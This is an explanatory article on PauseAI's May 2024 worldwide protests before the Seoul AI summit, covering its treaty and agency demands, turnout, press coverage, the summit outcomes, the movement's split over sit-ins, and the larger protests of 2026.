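On Monday 13 May 2024, three months after the protest over OpenAI's Pentagon work, PauseAI supporters gathered in cities around the world to repeat the group's standing demand for a halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted to reach the ministers going to the second international AI summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom were to co-host on 21 and 22 May, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme*. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) quotes the aim from PauseAI's website, which was to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" going to Seoul "to be the adults in the room".

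### What PauseAI asked for

PauseAI still thought that no country or company would stop alone, so it wanted a treaty to create an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's approval before a large training run and again before deploying the resulting model. DailyAI pointed out that Altman had also suggested an agency of this kind.

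Approval before training is the more demanding half. In a draft of its event page, PauseAI wrote that rules and hardware restrictions had to apply before training began, because it is very difficult to control how a capability spreads once somebody has achieved it. A company whose finished model fails a safety test still has the model, and someone could steal or leak it.

The draft also asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone, and asked those invited to Seoul to put safety before economic growth. The argument for urgency was less careful, because PauseAI called human extinction "not only" possible "but also likely" based on average estimates between 9% and 40%, which are alarming but all below 50%.

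PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* cites two environmental treaties as evidence that governments can agree to restrict a dangerous technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which has been slowly recovering. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 banned or severely restricted several long-lasting poisons, including the insecticide DDT.

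These examples show that a global ban can work, but they are easier cases. Scientists could measure the harm those chemicals did, and a treaty could list the chemicals by name. PauseAI wanted governments to prevent future harm by stopping companies from building systems that did not exist yet.

PauseAI seems to have expected ministers to find this hard to follow. It proposed that summit attendees study AI safety beforehand and for a few days during the summit. The syllabus included the orthogonality thesis (a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources).

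### Places and turnout

*Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024), published in TIME, reported protests in thirteen countries. DailyAI counted fourteen cities. Both figures can be correct if the United States, with protests in New York and San Francisco, was the only country with protests in two cities. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, covered the San Francisco protest.

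| Place | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| London | "20 or so" | Gordon |
| San Francisco | About a dozen | KQED |
| New York, Sydney, São Paulo | No count found | DailyAI |
| Germany and Norway, cities not named | No count found | Gordon |

No total attendance figure has been found either. If the twelve cities without a count had averaged as many people as San Francisco, the total would have been about 175. PauseAI had protested in London and San Francisco since its first month, so the crowds elsewhere may well have been smaller.

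Neither known count is evidence that the protests had grown. Some months earlier, Meindertsma had said PauseAI's largest protest drew "maybe 20" people, and London only matched that. About a dozen people came in San Francisco, compared with "dozens" in February. The military issue may have drawn extra people in February, but that protest was also held at the end of the working day, while this one was on a Monday morning. By May, PauseAI could organise protests in many countries at once, but with very few people in each.

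### London and San Francisco

In London the protesters stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". They also had complaints beyond the demand for a treaty. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that AI companies had shown they could not be trusted because they mistreated their workers and trained their models by "stealing" other people's work. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for freelance work had fallen dramatically since ChatGPT came out, but that she came mainly because she feared what later models might do.

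Another protester, Anthony Bailey, thought the systems that humans could most easily lose control of were also the most economically valuable. He therefore expected companies to build these systems unless someone persuaded them of the danger.

In San Francisco, protesters addressed OpenAI's engineers as much as ministers. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". Liron Shapira, a PauseAI spokesperson, told KQED that AI was only "a few more steps" from exceeding human intelligence, and that nobody knew how to control such a system. He hoped regulators in Seoul would set a precedent that companies had no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority.

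OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a new version of its GPT-4 model, in a livestream the same morning. The timing was apparently a coincidence, since PauseAI had chosen its date because of the summit. The new model answered faster, handled audio and video, and could read a person's mood from their face. DailyAI called it more powerful than GPT-4, which would put it above PauseAI's proposed limit. But speed and new kinds of input do not obviously make a model more dangerous. The proposed agency would have had to decide cases like this constantly, and "more powerful than GPT-4" would have given it little guidance.

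### The coverage

Most headlines about the February protest had put the military first, and none had presented a pause as the demand. In May, TIME's headline described protesters as "demanding a pause", KQED's said they were calling for one, and DailyAI's said they were demanding "a halt to training". These are only three articles, but they suggest that tying a protest to a news event related to its demand could avoid the problem Elmore had in February. The summit gave journalists a reason to write about the protests that week, and it did not distract from the main demand as the Pentagon contract had, because PauseAI hoped to get its pause at a summit.

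The articles differed in how they handled disagreement. Gordon spent much of her article on the case for worrying. She quoted a report commissioned by the US government that compared advanced AI's potential to destabilise global security with the introduction of nuclear weapons. She then wrote that experts were "somewhat divided", and contrasted the views of three pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI could lead to human extinction. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had said in December 2023 that AI would bring many benefits and that people were "exploiting the fear about the technology".

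LeCun's remark was five months old, so he was not responding to the protests. The part Gordon quoted is about other people's motives and the harm of scaring the public. Readers learn that an eminent researcher disagrees with the protesters, but not why he thinks they are wrong. The article then ends with Bailey's argument about profit.

KQED covered the protest as local news about OpenAI. It quoted no critics, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. It took care to explain that PauseAI was not asking for a pause on routine AI products. DailyAI was the most doubtful that the protests would succeed. It pointed out that protests had been effective against nuclear weapons and genetically modified food, but that world leaders recognized those dangers more widely than the dangers of AI.

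### What the Seoul summit produced

"We need an international treaty," Meindertsma said in a press statement, adding that only the people in the room in Seoul could stop the race. The summit was unlikely to produce one. PauseAI itself had described it in advance as a "mini virtual summit" to follow up on the Bletchley declaration, and by the time of the protests, Brazil's government and the software maker Mozilla had decided not to attend.

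The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI on 21 May. According to Hogan Lovells' *Digital transformation notes May 2024* (2024), they committed to closer cooperation and intended to make their approaches to regulation gradually more consistent. They did not agree to a pause, a treaty or an agency. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but was not among the Seoul signatories. By PauseAI's own reasoning, a pause among the eleven signatories would not have held, because it would have left out a major competitor.

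The summit outcome closest to the protesters' demands was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks defining which risks from their models they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This is a kind of conditional pause, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has crossed them, whereas PauseAI had wanted an outside agency to do both.

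The promises did give campaigners something to hold companies to. In mid-2025 about 60 people joined a PauseAI protest against Google DeepMind, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. They accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without honouring the risk assessment commitments it had made in Seoul.

### PauseAI and the first summit

PauseAI had some reason to think small protests could influence governments, if its account of 2023 is right. Its first goal had been to get one government to organise a summit, and PauseAI writes that the British government announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". It clearly implies that the protest was a cause, though it does not say so outright.

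The dates cast some doubt on whether PauseAI's protests influenced the summit. The British government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, less than three weeks after the earliest protest on PauseAI's own list began on 19 May. The government must have spent some of that time preparing the announcement.

According to Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the group's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Seven people attended the Brussels protest on 23 May.

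Ministers were hearing the same warnings from people with far better access. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six days later all three signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The government would very probably have announced its summit without the protests. An official's recollection or an internal document could show otherwise, but PauseAI cites no such evidence, and the fact that the announcement followed the protests does not show that they caused it.

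### Sit-ins or lawful protest

The reports from London and San Francisco describe chants, speeches and signs, and mention no arrests. Kirchner was willing to break the law, and PauseAI US says Elmore had expelled him for that reason.

Kirchner went on to co-found Stop AI. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested some of them. The group's demands were also more drastic than PauseAI's. In a call to action quoted in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, Stop AI demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and "permanently ban the development of AGI".

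The practical argument for blockades is that OpenAI's staff can't walk past a dozen people sitting in the doorway as easily as they can past a dozen holding signs. Supporters can also argue that an arrest matters little if everyone's life is at stake. But PauseAI needs politicians who are willing to meet it, and blocking a door gives them a reason to refuse. The same objection applies to Stop AI, whose demands also depend on politicians.

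Both sides of this split rejected violence. When somebody attacked Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned it.

The argument over lawbreaking has since spread beyond these two groups. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, described a 27-year-old who had led sit-ins at OpenAI as part of a larger movement of young people giving up careers to oppose AI. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered at its San Francisco headquarters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). By 2 December, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the same building. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger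 is and how open they are to drastic measures.

### Turnout since 2024

Crowds stayed small through 2025 and grew in 2026. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI, but its focus was broader than that. One of the other organisers, Pull the Plug, campaigns against harm from current AI products, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that one speaker, who had won a legal case against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI. The turnout is therefore not a count of people who want a pause.

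The main demand had changed since May 2024. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly back a pause, which had been a lesser request in the draft for 13 May. PauseAI now presented this as a first step towards binding international rules.

San Francisco had its own protest in March 2026, for which no crowd count has turned up, and a larger march on 11 July. The July march similarly demanded that every major lab's chief executive commit to pausing if all the other major labs credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he took part because he admired this demand as one companies could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, also put the crowd in the hundreds. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*,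 and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered two smaller San Francisco protests that autumn.

In September, Miller told Foot everything had "completely changed" within a week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. Larger rallies followed (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026; Techkoll, *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen*, 2026).

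| Date in 2026 | Place | Turnout | Organiser | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | More than 300 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | PauseAI |
| 11 July | San Francisco | "Low hundreds" | Stop the AI Race | Sloan |
| 17 September | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | About two dozen | Stop the AI Race | Torrez |
| 20 October | San Francisco, OpenAI | About two dozen | Irreplaceable | KQED |
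| 21 November | Not stated | Around 1,000 | PauseAI | Mills |
| 5 December | Stockholm | Several hundred | Pause AI Sverige | Techkoll |
| 5 December | London | Hundreds | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Mills |

The largest figure is the least certain, since it comes from a single sentence by Mills, who does not say where the rally took place. Even without it, the marches of 2026 were more than ten times the size of the London protest in May 2024. Some protests stayed small, though. About two dozen people came to the rally at OpenAI's office on 20 October, roughly twice as many as in May 2024, whereas the July march had set off from there with hundreds. The October rally was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses, and its cause had been in the news for weeks.
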